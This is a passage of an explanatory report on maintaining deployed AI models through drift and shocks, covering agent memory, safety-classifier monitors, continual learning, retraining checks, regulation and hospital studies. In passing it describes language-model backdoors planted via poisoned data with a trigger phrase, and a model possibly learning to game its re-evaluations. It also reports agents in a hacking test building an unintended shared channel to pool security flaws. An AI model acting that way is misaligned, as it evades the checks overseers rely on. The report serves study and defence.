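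Some features of the Meta experiment favour separate histories. Each history had its own limit of 100,000 tokens, so the agent could store more in total than in a single history with the same limit. The researchers also chose the five kinds of memory while working on the benchmark's tasks. Poker and database questions are easy to tell apart, whereas the airline's agent would have to distinguish a refund request under the old rule from one under the new rule. The scores are not directly comparable with the original ones, because Philip and colleagues added a task and changed the conditions of two others.

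Keeping a long history can also be expensive. In *Measure Learning at Steady State*, Bajaj (2026) gave two versions of GPT-5.6 a sequence of 174 questions about one Formula 1 database. On the last 40 questions, the Luna version needed about one query per question with its full history, compared with about five without it. Overall, it answered 74 questions correctly with the history and 65 to 67 without it. But the prompt had grown from about 4,000 to 95,000 tokens, and the total cost had more than doubled, from about $4.50 to $9.92. Automatic summaries kept the prompt near 26,000 tokens but raised the cost further, to $12.73. Bajaj ran each model only once with its full history. The database never changed, so the study measured the cost of keeping a history but not the ability to adapt.

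Selecting what to keep may reduce this cost. *REM* (2026) reports that summaries and transcripts of earlier work did not help coding agents, which solved 22 to 24 of 99 tasks with them and 23 without. A more selective memory raised the success rate over three runs from 24.9% to 27.6% and lowered the cost by 17%. The higher success rate could be due to chance. Of 297 paired attempts, 20 succeeded only with the memory and 12 only without it, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a fifth of the time.

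No single memory product suits every model. *SCLATE* (2026) tested ten models and found that every memory setup beat having none. But in 11 of 50 comparisons, adding a separate memory system to an agent program's built-in memory lowered the score.

### Detecting shifts in the inputs of safety classifiers

Developers also surround language models with safety classifiers, smaller models that screen requests and outputs for harmful content. These classifiers usually have fixed weights too, and new topics or slang can make them unreliable. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* tested a monitor that uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare a classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set of earlier ones. The study covered four classifiers and five types of shift in 800 runs.

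The monitor raised an alarm after the shift in 91.5% of runs. Excluding runs where it also raised one on a matching stream without a shift, the detection rate was 86.8%. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was about 40 prompts. On streams without a shift, the false-alarm rate was between 2.0% and 9.5%, depending on the classifier, compared with at most 1% for the martingale monitor in the same study.

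Real traffic is more varied than these test streams. When the researcher mixed different kinds of prompts, false alarms became 5.4 times as frequent unless the monitor was recalibrated on representative traffic. That increase would raise a 5% false-alarm rate to 27%.

The detection rate is also a poor guide to lost accuracy. The reference prompts were harmless, while most of the prompts after the shift were harmful, so a classifier that correctly gives harmful prompts high scores will set off the alarm. If new slang makes harmful prompts look harmless, the scores may hardly change and the monitor may not raise an alarm. Operators still need people to label a random sample of recent prompts to measure accuracy.

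In the same study, the researcher tried to correct the classifiers' stated uncertainty after an alarm by giving more weight to reference prompts that resembled the new ones. This failed without warning for three of the four classifiers because the weighting method could tell old prompts from new ones perfectly. It therefore gave every reference prompt the same minimum weight, which is the same as not reweighting. Compressing the classifiers' internal features to 32 numbers before weighting made the stated uncertainty more reliable for two of them, but the researcher checked this on only one type of shift.

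### The dispute over weights that change during use

The argument for changing the weights during use is that text outside the model is a poor substitute for skill. Oxford Martin AIGI gives the example of an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, which was trained in January. It doesn't know about software libraries released in March, and it repeats a mistake that its users have corrected a hundred times. *UniMem* (2026) argues that models do not reliably turn retrieved examples into reusable behaviour, and that finding and reading the examples takes time and computation. A lesson stored in the weights also would not lengthen the prompt, as retrieved text does.

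In June 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a major bottleneck that would not disappear within a few years. Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that the problem was easier than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Others doubted that a solution was necessary. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expected larger systems with the existing workarounds to become indistinguishable from human learners.

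Some of the optimism came from two Google designs. Titans attaches a small memory module to a frozen model and updates the module's weights when something surprising happens. Nested Learning combines layers that change quickly with layers that change slowly. The largest model built with Nested Learning had 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model. Bing Liu, a specialist in continual learning at the University of Illinois Chicago, told Transformer that it probably just made models "forget a little bit less".

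The Oxford essay objects to continual learning more on grounds of safety than feasibility. If CodeBot learns from its users, the evaluation done before release no longer describes the model in use. CodeBot might pick up attack techniques from security researchers with legitimate questions. It might also learn that people who protest a refusal are usually honest, and so refuse less often, even if nobody has attacked it. An operator can delete a harmful document from a retrieval system, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. Constant re-evaluation has a drawback too, because the model might learn how to pass the tests.

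The essay suggests logging what a model learns, separating the parts that learn from the parts that implement safety behaviour, certifying models continuously, and limiting how far they may drift from the version that evaluators tested. It describes none of these as fully developed. A drift limit, for example, could easily miss a dangerous change in behaviour. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 asks for help with a weapon, and the model goes from refusing 99% of such prompts to refusing 1%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence on those prompts is about 4.5, but averaged over all prompts it is only 0.00045. To catch such a change, the limit would have to apply separately to sensitive topics.

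Stored text can also make an evaluation outdated, although the essay distinguishes systems by whether their weights change. Sonnet's poker results changed drastically when it had a notepad. Philip and colleagues recount a more serious case from a 2026 OpenAI test of hacking ability. Separate agents created a shared message board that nobody had intended, used it to pass on security flaws they had found, and together achieved what no single agent could. Evaluators would not have predicted this from testing an agent with an empty memory. The main difference from a change in weights is that operators can erase stored text and return to the model that evaluators tested, provided they find every copy.

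### What developers had released by late 2026

As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that a leading developer had released a general-purpose model whose weights change as people use it. The products that adapt use the methods described above. ChatGPT and Claude store information about users outside the model, Claude Code and Codex condense long histories, and Google's customers can train additional weights before deploying a model.

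Developers still release models as numbered versions, but new versions come out quickly. Benchmarks on Snorkel AI's site list Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. A version number doesn't guarantee that the weights stay the same, and Oxford Martin AIGI notes that developers disclose little about how often they update a deployed model. Operators can rerun a fixed set of test questions every day to check for unannounced changes.

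## Checking and releasing an updated model

Operators who update a model themselves need to check it with more than a fixed set of test questions, especially when they are rushed, because a model can learn the wrong patterns from data gathered during a crisis.

### Misleading data from a crisis

Labels from the first days after a change are often incomplete. Suppose fraud rises to 3% of card payments, and customers report 60% of frauds within ten days. If a bank trains on ten-day-old payments and counts every unreported one as legitimate, its labels will show a fraud rate of only 1.8%. Customers may also notice large thefts sooner than small ones, which would train the new model to let small thefts through.

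Other data are accurate but reflect temporary conditions. The "eight weeks of zeros" that disrupted retailers' forecasts in 2020 were real sales figures, but a model retrained on them alone would have ordered almost nothing for the reopening. Sales records also understate demand for anything that sells out. If a shop sells its last 40 bags of flour by noon, it records a demand of 40 even if more customers want flour that afternoon.

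In data poisoning, attackers plant examples in the data a system will learn from. Fast retraining can make this easier because a short training window contains fewer genuine cases. Fifty planted cases make up 0.5% of an archive of 10,000 cases but 10% of the 500 cases from last week.

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 documents planted in the training data were enough to install a backdoor in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. In this experiment, a trigger phrase made the models produce gibberish. The largest model needed no more planted documents than the smallest, although it had trained on over 20 times as much text. An ordinary accuracy test would miss the backdoor because the test questions don't contain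 the trigger.

Developers can limit how many training cases come from any one account or website. They can also train with and without a suspicious source and compare the results on cases that trusted staff have labelled. A third option is to use statistics that extreme values barely affect, such as the median. If 450 honest reports give a delivery time of 2 days and 50 planted ones give 100 days, the mean rises to 11.8 days but the median stays at 2. After a shock, however, the first genuine reports of the new situation are also few and extreme, so a filter against poisoning may discard the cases the model needs.

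### Feedback loops

A model's decisions can distort the data used to retrain it. Suppose that in a recession a lender refuses all self-employed applicants except the 10% whose bank statements reassure its loan officers. Of those accepted, 4% default, while 24% of those refused would have defaulted. The bank statements aren't in the training data, so a retrained model predicts a 4% default rate for all self-employed applicants and approves them all, even though 22% would default.

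More data of the same kind would only make the lender more confident in the wrong figure. To correct the figure, the lender can approve a random 2% of the applicants it would otherwise refuse and count each of them 50 times in training. With 200 such loans, it can estimate the 24% default rate to within about six percentage points. About 48 of the 200 borrowers will default, so the lender may want to keep these loans small.

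A hospital alert can cause the opposite error. Suppose that of 100 patients who trigger a sepsis alert, 40 would develop sepsis without treatment, and early treatment prevents 30 of these cases. The records then show sepsis in only 10 of the 100. A model retrained on these records may stop raising the alert, and the 30 preventable cases would return. Doctors can't withhold treatment at random to get better data, but they can record who was treated after an alert. Analysts can then estimate the untreated risk if some comparable patients went without early treatment.

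### Tests on stored cases

The first check tests the updated model on a fixed set of labelled cases that the team never uses for training. It shows whether the update has damaged older abilities that still matter. After concept drift, some of the labels are out of date, so the team has to remove or relabel those cases. Otherwise, the test would mark the new triage software wrong for admitting patients with a cough during an epidemic.

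A frozen test also becomes less reliable if a team uses it to choose among many candidates. Suppose 20 candidates all have a true accuracy of 90% and make independent errors. On 500 test cases, the best of them will score about 92.5% by luck. The team should therefore use other data to choose a candidate and run the frozen test once, at the end.

The second check tests the model on the newest labelled cases. These must come from after the training period, because a random split would put cases from the same days into both the training and test sets and hide any further change.

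Next, the team counts negative flips, cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Average accuracy does not show them because it reflects only the difference between gains and losses. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) illustrates this with two updates that change accuracy by the same amount, although out of 10 cases, one loses 1 correct answer and the other loses 3.

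In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) counted negative flips in updates of small open language models. The table shows their results on 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

| Update | Change in accuracy (points) | Old correct answers | Lost after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | +2.1 | 1,245 | 365 (29%) |
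| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 | 951 | 277 (29%) |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | +1.8 | 826 | 234 (28%) |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | +8.2 | 999 | 274 (27%) |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2 | 880 | 217 (25%) |

Qwen3 lost 365 correct answers and gained about 428, so the net improvement of 63 questions came from nearly 800 changes. Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses, since none of the old models got more than 42% of the questions right. On school mathematics problems, where Qwen2.5 was right about 90% of the time, Qwen3 lost only 2.6% of the correct answers. But luck doesn't explain all the losses. In the multiple-choice tests, they were concentrated among the old model's low-confidence answers, but this was less so in mathematics and even less in programming.

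Negative flips are especially harmful when people have learned from experience which of a model's answers to trust. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that they are most likely when an update adds new classes, such as when an X-ray classifier has to recognize a new disease. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes methods that cap the rate of negative flips and train the new model to imitate the old one's answers. After concept drift, the new model should imitate only the old answers that are still correct.

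Another option is to keep both models and send risky cases to the old one. Sheng and Lu tested this in three examples, sending 10% of cases to the old model. Only one showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points on 164 programming problems, or about three problems. In the other two, the old model introduced as many errors as it fixed, or slightly more. Sheng and Lu also chose the warning signals for risky cases after seeing the results, so the method needs a proper trial before anyone relies on it.

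### Silent running and staged release

In silent running, also called shadow deployment, the new model receives every live case alongside the old one, but only the old model's output takes effect. This shows how the new model behaves inside a working system, which tests on stored cases can't do. It reveals missing inputs, slow responses and how much work the new model would create. If the new model flags 6% of payments for review and the old one flags 2%, the fraud team would need three times as many reviewers.

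The trial should include any other systems that use the model's output. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), gives a hypothetical example. A hospital uses one program to estimate the risk of surgery. Its scores influence a second program, which advises on anaesthesia, and a third, which monitors patients on the ward and sets looser alarm thresholds for those at low risk. If the vendor recalibrates the first program, its scores become more accurate, but the other two may receive scores outside the range on which their makers validated those programs, and the ward alarms could get worse even though nobody has changed the monitoring program.

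Silent running can't show what happens when people act on the new model's output. If only the new model would approve an applicant, the lender still rejects them and never learns whether they would have repaid. To find out, operators release the new model to a small share of users, perhaps 1%, and increase the share in steps if nothing goes wrong. They should choose these users at random. Developers sometimes ask for volunteers, as CERRE describes, but volunteers may use the system differently from other users.

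### Why rare outcomes take so long to check

Suppose half the cases go to each version, and the operators want to know whether the new one has raised the rate of some serious error from p to q. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, they need about

n = 6.2 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

cases per version. The factor 6.2 is (1.645 + 0.84)², from the bell-curve values for 5% and 80%. The last column assumes 1,000 decisions a day and immediate outcomes.

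| Error rate to detect | Cases per version | Duration of the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 155 | Under a day |
| 1% to 2% | 1,820 | 4 days |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 18,500 | 37 days |
| 0.01% to 0.02% | 185,000 | About a year |

A trial must run about ten times as long to detect an error that is ten times rarer. If n cases pass without an error, the operators can be 95% sure only that the error rate is below about 3/n. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, they need 30,000 cases without an error. If the system receives 30,000 cases a month, that takes a month when the new model handles all the traffic and more than eight years when it handles 1%.

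After a shock, delaying a release can also let errors continue. If the old model makes 100 extra errors a day and the new one would prevent them all, a 37-day trial that leaves half the cases with the old model allows 1,850 extra errors. A team would often do better to check common errors for a few days, release the new model widely, and keep counting the rare ones. If a single rare error could kill someone, the team should instead limit the new model to situations where a person can still catch the error.

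### Rollback

Operators have to prepare a rollback before the release. They need to keep the old weights, the matching thresholds and the code that prepares the inputs, since an old model can fail on data in a new format. They should also decide which result will trigger the rollback and who can order it, and rehearse the rollback itself. If the shock has made the old version unsafe as well, the system should return to its fallback rule.

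A rollback doesn't reverse the decisions the faulty version has already made. The lender still has the loans that version approved, and its records now contain outcomes that the faulty version influenced. If every record includes the version that made the decision, the team can find these cases and correct for them in the next training run.

### Updates approved in advance in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traditionally authorises medical software in a fixed form, and many later changes require a new application. In 2019, it proposed an alternative for AI, the predetermined change control plan, according to *A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence*. A manufacturer submits the plan with its original application and can later make the changes it describes without applying again. According to *Regulating digital surgery to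 balance safety and innovation*, the plan contains a description of the changes, a protocol with acceptance criteria for carrying them out, and an assessment of benefits and risks.

Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, has already received an update under such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* reports that the new version had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity and specificity, the shares of sick and healthy patients it classifies correctly. No patient could appear in both the training and the test data. The manufacturer also had to show that the update was not inferior to the previous version in subgroups of patients, to guard against improving results for most patients while worsening them for a few.

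Of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, only 28 (16.7%) had such a plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, and 15 of those were in radiology. These figures don't show how often or how quickly manufacturers update models under these plans. Outsiders may also find it hard to judge the changes. Afdideh and colleagues cite audits in which FDA submissions left out technical details needed to evaluate a model's reliability.

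### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest requirements on high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring and many medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. If they continue to learn after release, developers must eliminate feedback loops from biased outputs or reduce them as far as possible. Where appropriate, developers must also take measures to prevent and detect data poisoning. The article allows developers to use backup plans to achieve robustness but sets no numerical limits.

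Under Article 43, a "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment, which checks whether a system meets the act's requirements. CERRE explains that a change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. Changes to a system that continues to learn are exempt if the provider defined them in advance and, according to the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, had them assessed at that time. Even routine retraining can be a borderline case, as in CERRE's example of a recruitment tool that an employer periodically retrains on the latest twelve months of applications. The retraining may slightly change how the tool performs for different demographic groups.

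Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to check whether it still complies. The original act called for a binding template for the monitoring plan. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027.

The same regulation postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Articles 43 and 72 keep the general start date of 2 August 2026. But they concern only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems were also postponed, so these two articles should have little practical effect before the later dates.

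Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This exemption could discourage repairs, because a provider whose old system fails after a shock may hesitate to redesign it if doing so brings the whole system under the act.

### Updates nobody foresaw

A plan must specify the type of repair, but not the event that makes it necessary. For example, a plan that allows the manufacturer to retrain on the latest 60 days of data, with the same inputs and outputs, can cover an unexpected pandemic. It can't cover what may be the most important repairs: adding a new input, such as the result of a test that did not exist when the regulator approved the plan, or a new purpose, such as recognising a new disease on X-rays.

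The acceptance criteria can also block a useful update. Suppose a plan requires a sensitivity of 80%, and a shock lowers the current version's sensitivity to 50%. An update that reaches 70% would help patients but fail the criterion, so the worse version stays in use unless the hospital switches it off. A manufacturer could propose a second criterion that lets an update replace a failing version if the update is clearly better on recent cases. A doctor would then confirm each result until the model met the original standard. The regulator would have to accept this arrangement before the shock.

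European law leaves somewhat more room for unplanned changes, which are substantial only if they affect compliance or the intended purpose. When a change is substantial, EU guidance on product rules lets the provider skip tests of anything it did not affect, according to CERRE. Providers can also describe a wide range of changes in the first assessment, but they then need evidence that the system stays safe across that range. If a hospital can't wait for its vendor and makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system itself, it takes on the legal duties of a provider. The 2026 regulation requires the original vendor to help with documentation, known failure modes and technical access, but the hospital still has to carry out the new assessment during the crisis.

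## What studies of deployed models show, and what is missing

Retraining schedules and rules for updates depend on how fast models deteriorate in use and how well repairs work. There is little direct evidence on either, and one of the most widely quoted figures comes from a simulation.

### Simulated ageing

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, reported that 91% of the cases they examined got worse with age. They paired four standard types of model with 32 datasets, which gave 128 combinations, and ran 20,000 simulated deployments for each. Every run picked a random date, trained a model on the year before it, and tested the model on later data. With MSE for the mean squared error, t for the training date and a for the model's age, they tracked the ratio

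E = MSE(t + a) / MSE(t)

Vela and colleagues found that, on one dataset, a neural network stayed accurate for about a year and then failed abruptly, while a linear model stayed accurate for several years. In other cases, the typical error hardly changed but the spread of errors grew. They concluded that data drift alone is not enough to predict when a model will fail, because the choice of model also matters.

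The 91% can't be taken as the failure rate of deployed models, because the researchers give no threshold for how far the error had to rise, and 26 of their 32 datasets are share prices or flight delays. The other six cover the weather in Basel and waiting times at four outpatient clinics. Some of the failures may have occurred because a random forest averages outcomes from its training data, so it can't forecast a share price above the highest one in that data. If the price grows steadily, the forecasts will eventually be too low.

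Simulated ageing also leaves out most of what happens in deployment. Nobody acted on these forecasts or repaired the models, and the records had no gaps. The study did not test the effect of shocks either, because the researchers deliberately chose data in which the outcome never changed abruptly.

### Surgery during the first wave

The pandemic was such a shock, and hospital records let researchers test models on data from that period. In *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues (2024) used 102,666 surgical cases from 2014 to 2019 at a university hospital in Munich to build 269 models that predict whether a patient will die in hospital after an operation. They then tested the models on 4,802 patients from January to March 2020 and 2,251 from April and May.

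The average AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.87. The area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR) fell much further, from 0.22 to 0.07. Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, and AUPR averages it over all alert thresholds. Guessing would give an AUPR of about 0.01, since about 1% of patients died in each period.

AUPR can fall so far because survivors vastly outnumber deaths. Suppose a model flags 70% of the patients who will die. If the share of survivors it also flags rises from 2.5% to 9%, the number of alerts triples and the share of alerts that are correct falls from 22% to 7%. The rise looks small on the scale that AUROC uses.

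Kagerbauer and colleagues also tried to make the models more robust in advance by training only on the last six months, rescaling the numerical inputs, or giving older data less weight. None of these methods prevented the decline. The third was a weak test of down-weighting older data, because the researchers apparently multiplied the input values by the weight instead of reducing the influence of old cases on training.

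A bigger problem is that the first-wave test included only 22 deaths. The reported p-values are below 0.001, but they come from comparing many models on those same deaths. They show that the models declined together, but not that a different 22 deaths would have given the same result.

*Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* (Andonov, Ulm and colleagues, 2023) follows the same hospital until October 2021. The table shows its results for two versions of a model made of many decision trees. One was trained without pandemic data, and the other was also trained on data from the first wave.

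| Test period | Deaths | Old model: AUROC | Old model: AUPR | Retrained: AUROC | Retrained: AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–May 2020 | 22 | 0.914 | 0.074 | – | – |
| June–September 2020 | 61 | 0.931 | 0.150 | 0.907 | 0.052 |
| October 2020–May 2021 | 125 | 0.944 | 0.177 | 0.942 | 0.174 |
| June–October 2021 | 65 | 0.944 | 0.118 | 0.937 | 0.136 |

The old model had an AUROC of 0.951 and an AUPR of 0.144 on pre-pandemic data. Its performance recovered without any changes to the model as the hospital's work partly returned to normal. The retrained version did worse in the summer of 2020, so Andonov and colleagues advise against retraining too early.

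This comparison is weak support for that advice, though the advice may be sound. First-wave patients made up only about 2% of the new training data, so they are unlikely to have caused such a large drop. In the same study, a retrained neural network reached an AUROC of only 0.877 on held-out cases from its own training period, compared with 0.942 for its predecessor. The retraining itself may have gone badly, which a check before release could have revealed.

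### When the outcome becomes more or less common

Precision can also rise while a model gets worse. Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, trained a model on 40,309 visits to the emergency department in Southampton, England, to predict which patients the hospital would admit. Its AUROC fell from 0.856 on later visits before the pandemic to 0.826 on 4,726 visits during it. But its average precision rose because fewer people came in with wounds and other injuries, so a larger share of patients needed to be admitted.

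Let s be the share of admitted patients that the model flags, f the share of discharged patients that it flags, and π the share of all patients who are admitted. Then

precision = sπ / [sπ + f(1 − π)]

If s is 75%, f is 20% and π is 30%, precision is 62%. If π rises to 45% and the model deteriorates so that f is 25%, precision increases to 71%. A team that watched only precision would conclude the model had improved. AUROC does not depend on π in this way, because it compares one admitted patient with one discharged patient at a time.

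The US Veterans Health Administration scores more than five million people a year for their risk of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated these scores for 2016 to 2020 with the original formula. They found no significant decline in performance before the pandemic. Over the whole period, however, precision among the tenth of patients with the highest scores fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, adding about 18,000 false positives, while the AUROC stayed stable.

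Kolla and colleagues attribute the drop in precision partly to changes in how patients used care, but nearly all of it can be explained by the outcome becoming rarer, falling from 3.8% to 3.0% of patients. If the system always flags a tenth of patients, precision equals the share of true cases it catches, times the frequency of the outcome, divided by 0.1. The model caught 48% of true cases at both the start and the end, so the rarer outcome alone would have lowered precision to about 14.4%. This also fits their finding that performance declined just as much when they retrained the model without the inputs that had shifted most or mattered most.

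The extra false positives still take up staff time, but retraining would remove them only if the new model ranked patients better than the old one ever did. Kolla and colleagues also found that the predicted probabilities had become inaccurate for the patients at highest risk. Recalibration can correct that, but the same tenth of patients would still be flagged.

### Models that held up

Studies of models in live use are rare. In *Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals*, Sun, Depraetere and colleagues (2022) followed models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at three German hospitals in the first half of 2021, while staff used them every day. The average AUROC at discharge was 0.942, only slightly below the 0.948 on stored data. When the researchers ran the logged requests through models from the other hospitals, the average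 fell much further, to 0.863.

The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how the models would handle a sudden change. The training data ran until 2020, so the models had already learned from the first wave, and they were tested only a few months later. The figures at discharge also overstate how well the models predict, because by then a model has data from the whole stay and is partly detecting an illness instead of predicting it. The average AUROC was 0.831 at the end of the first day, when a warning is more useful.

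In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) examined the pandemic at two of these hospitals using old records rather than live use. They trained models on data up to 2017 or 2018 and tested them on each later year until 2021. No model's AUROC changed significantly. Calibration shifted for the delirium and sepsis models at the community hospital in Nürtingen, and slightly for the sepsis model at the specialised heart and diabetes centre.

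The alert rate changed more than AUROC did. In Nürtingen, the sepsis model flagged 11.9% of patients in 2018 and 17.2% in 2021, although 1.7% had sepsis in each year. At most 14% of flagged patients therefore had sepsis in 2018, and at most 10% in 2021. The rise in alerts began before the pandemic, and the researchers link it to patient records that grew longer every year. At the heart centre, the alert rate stayed near 13%.

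Cabanillas Silva and colleagues nevertheless found no loss of clinical usefulness. They measured it as net benefit, with N for the number of patients and p for the probability above which a doctor would act:

net benefit = (correct alerts − false alerts × p / (1 − p)) / N

At their sepsis threshold of about 2.7%, one correct alert outweighs 36 false ones, so five more false alerts per 100 patients count for no more than 0.14 missed cases. The Michigan sepsis case suggests that nurses who have to answer the alerts may weigh them differently.

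These models may have held up better than those in Munich for several reasons. The German replay tested whole calendar years, which dilutes a short drop in performance like the one in Toronto in April and May. The Munich models predicted a rarer outcome, and their patient group changed sharply when hospitals postponed planned operations.

Cabanillas Silva and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that the way an outcome is defined may also affect how stable calibration is. Calibration stayed stable for kidney injury, which was defined by laboratory values, whereas the labels for sepsis and delirium came from discharge codes, and coding habits change.

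| Setting | Outcome frequency | AUROC | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich, surgery | About 1% throughout | 0.92 to 0.87 | AUPR fell from 0.22 to 0.07 |
| Southampton, emergency care | Rose | 0.856 to 0.826 | Average precision rose |
| US veterans | 3.8% to 3.0% | Stable | Precision fell from 18.3% to 14.3% |
| Nürtingen, sepsis | 1.7% in 2018 and 2021 | 0.963 to 0.956 | Patients flagged rose from 11.9% to 17.2% |

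A model can also look stable because of when it is monitored. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* (2023) tracked a tool for managing blood cultures from October 2021 to September 2022. Its AUROC averaged 0.78, in line with earlier tests, and stayed within its control limits, even though 328 patients had COVID-19 and the training data included none. But the hospital had already been treating the disease for a year and a half when the monitoring began.

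### Monitoring at two NHS trusts

If no single measure is enough, hospitals need to track several. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that does this for two commercial products that read chest X-rays. "Federated" means that each hospital analyses its own images and shares only summaries. This test was also a simulation, in which the researchers fed stored X-rays through the system, 898 at one NHS trust and 564 at another. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, the company that makes the platform.

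The system monitored the images, the products' answers, and how often human readers accepted those answers. At the first trust, it flagged 78 unusual images, most of which had real quality problems such as poor positioning. For the answers, it ran a separate CUSUM chart for each finding and each direction of change, adjusted for age and sex. Four charts raised an alarm. Each chart had a 5% chance of a false alarm, so 40 charts would produce two alarms on average even if nothing had changed, and the researchers did not correct for this.

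Four readers at each trust reviewed 180 X-rays apiece in ten sessions over three months. At the first trust, where experienced radiographers had time set aside, agreement with the AI did not change. At the second, where junior doctors did the reviews around their clinical work, estimated agreement rose from about 71% in the first session to about 83% in the last. Because the study lacked true diagnoses, it can't show whether the junior doctors came to rely on the AI too much or learned correctly that it was reliable.

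The platform that Luis and colleagues used deleted raw monitoring data after 30 days, and the team collected the second trust's data too late, so two of the three kinds of monitoring have results from only one trust. The study's most practical lesson is that, under the same 30-day limit, a hospital that discovers a problem after two months would have lost the evidence of when it began. The study did not test what to do after an alarm.

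### What reaches the public record

Most US hospitals with predictive AI report that they monitor it. ASTP (2025), the technology office of the US health department, reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) reports that 79% of these hospitals did some monitoring after implementation and 82% had evaluated accuracy. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026) gives a much lower monitoring figure, 58.1%, and reports that most hospitals that did monitor lacked continuous drift detection.

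The gap may come from how researchers count. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* counts a hospital only if it monitors most or all of its models, and ASTP also notes that fewer hospitals meet that standard. All these figures are hospitals' own reports of whether they monitor, and they don't include what the hospitals found.

Manufacturers reveal little more. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, 2026) searched for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 to a registered trial. Twelve had posted results, and three had tested outcomes such as death or readmission. Lin, Jain and colleagues (*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025) found peer-reviewed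 research on 272 of 691 devices. This share is far higher because they counted any article that analysed a device's performance. Neither study measured how many manufacturers publish a device's accuracy after release.

Safety databases don't fill the gap. For *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched a US database of adverse events and safety notices from 18 European countries for reports on 903 devices. They found none for 826 of them. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the devices, half of them after 458 days or more, and 22 of those 43 had no report in either source. The absence of reports is therefore weak evidence that a device still works. These databases are also better suited to recording broken hardware and software crashes than a gradual loss of accuracy, which may not be apparent from any single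 incident.

In Europe, manufacturers must monitor medical devices after release. When the Dutch health inspectorate visited 13 providers in 2023 and 2024, it found shortcomings at all of them, and nearly half had no monitoring plan, according to *Navigating uncharted waters*. The European Society of Radiology recommends in *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations* (2025) that hospitals get access to continuously collected performance data.

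### Why the evidence is weak

Most of these studies are replays, in which a researcher runs a model on old records, often with complete data and with outcomes that would not have been available at the time. Replays don't capture doctors ignoring alerts, engineers postponing repairs, or predictions changing how patients are treated. They can show that a model would have deteriorated, but they are a poor guide to how quickly a real hospital would have noticed and recovered.

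These studies also cover very few shocks. The hospitals in Munich, Southampton, New York and Toronto had many patients between them, but they all experienced the same pandemic. A repair that worked for COVID-19 may fail after a cyberattack or a change of record system. Weather forecasting offers many more extreme events, but studies there compare forecasts, not ways of maintaining the models.

Researchers have often chosen their settings after the shock, as in the New York study and apparently in Toronto. An operator in February 2020 could not have known which training window or alarm threshold would work best.

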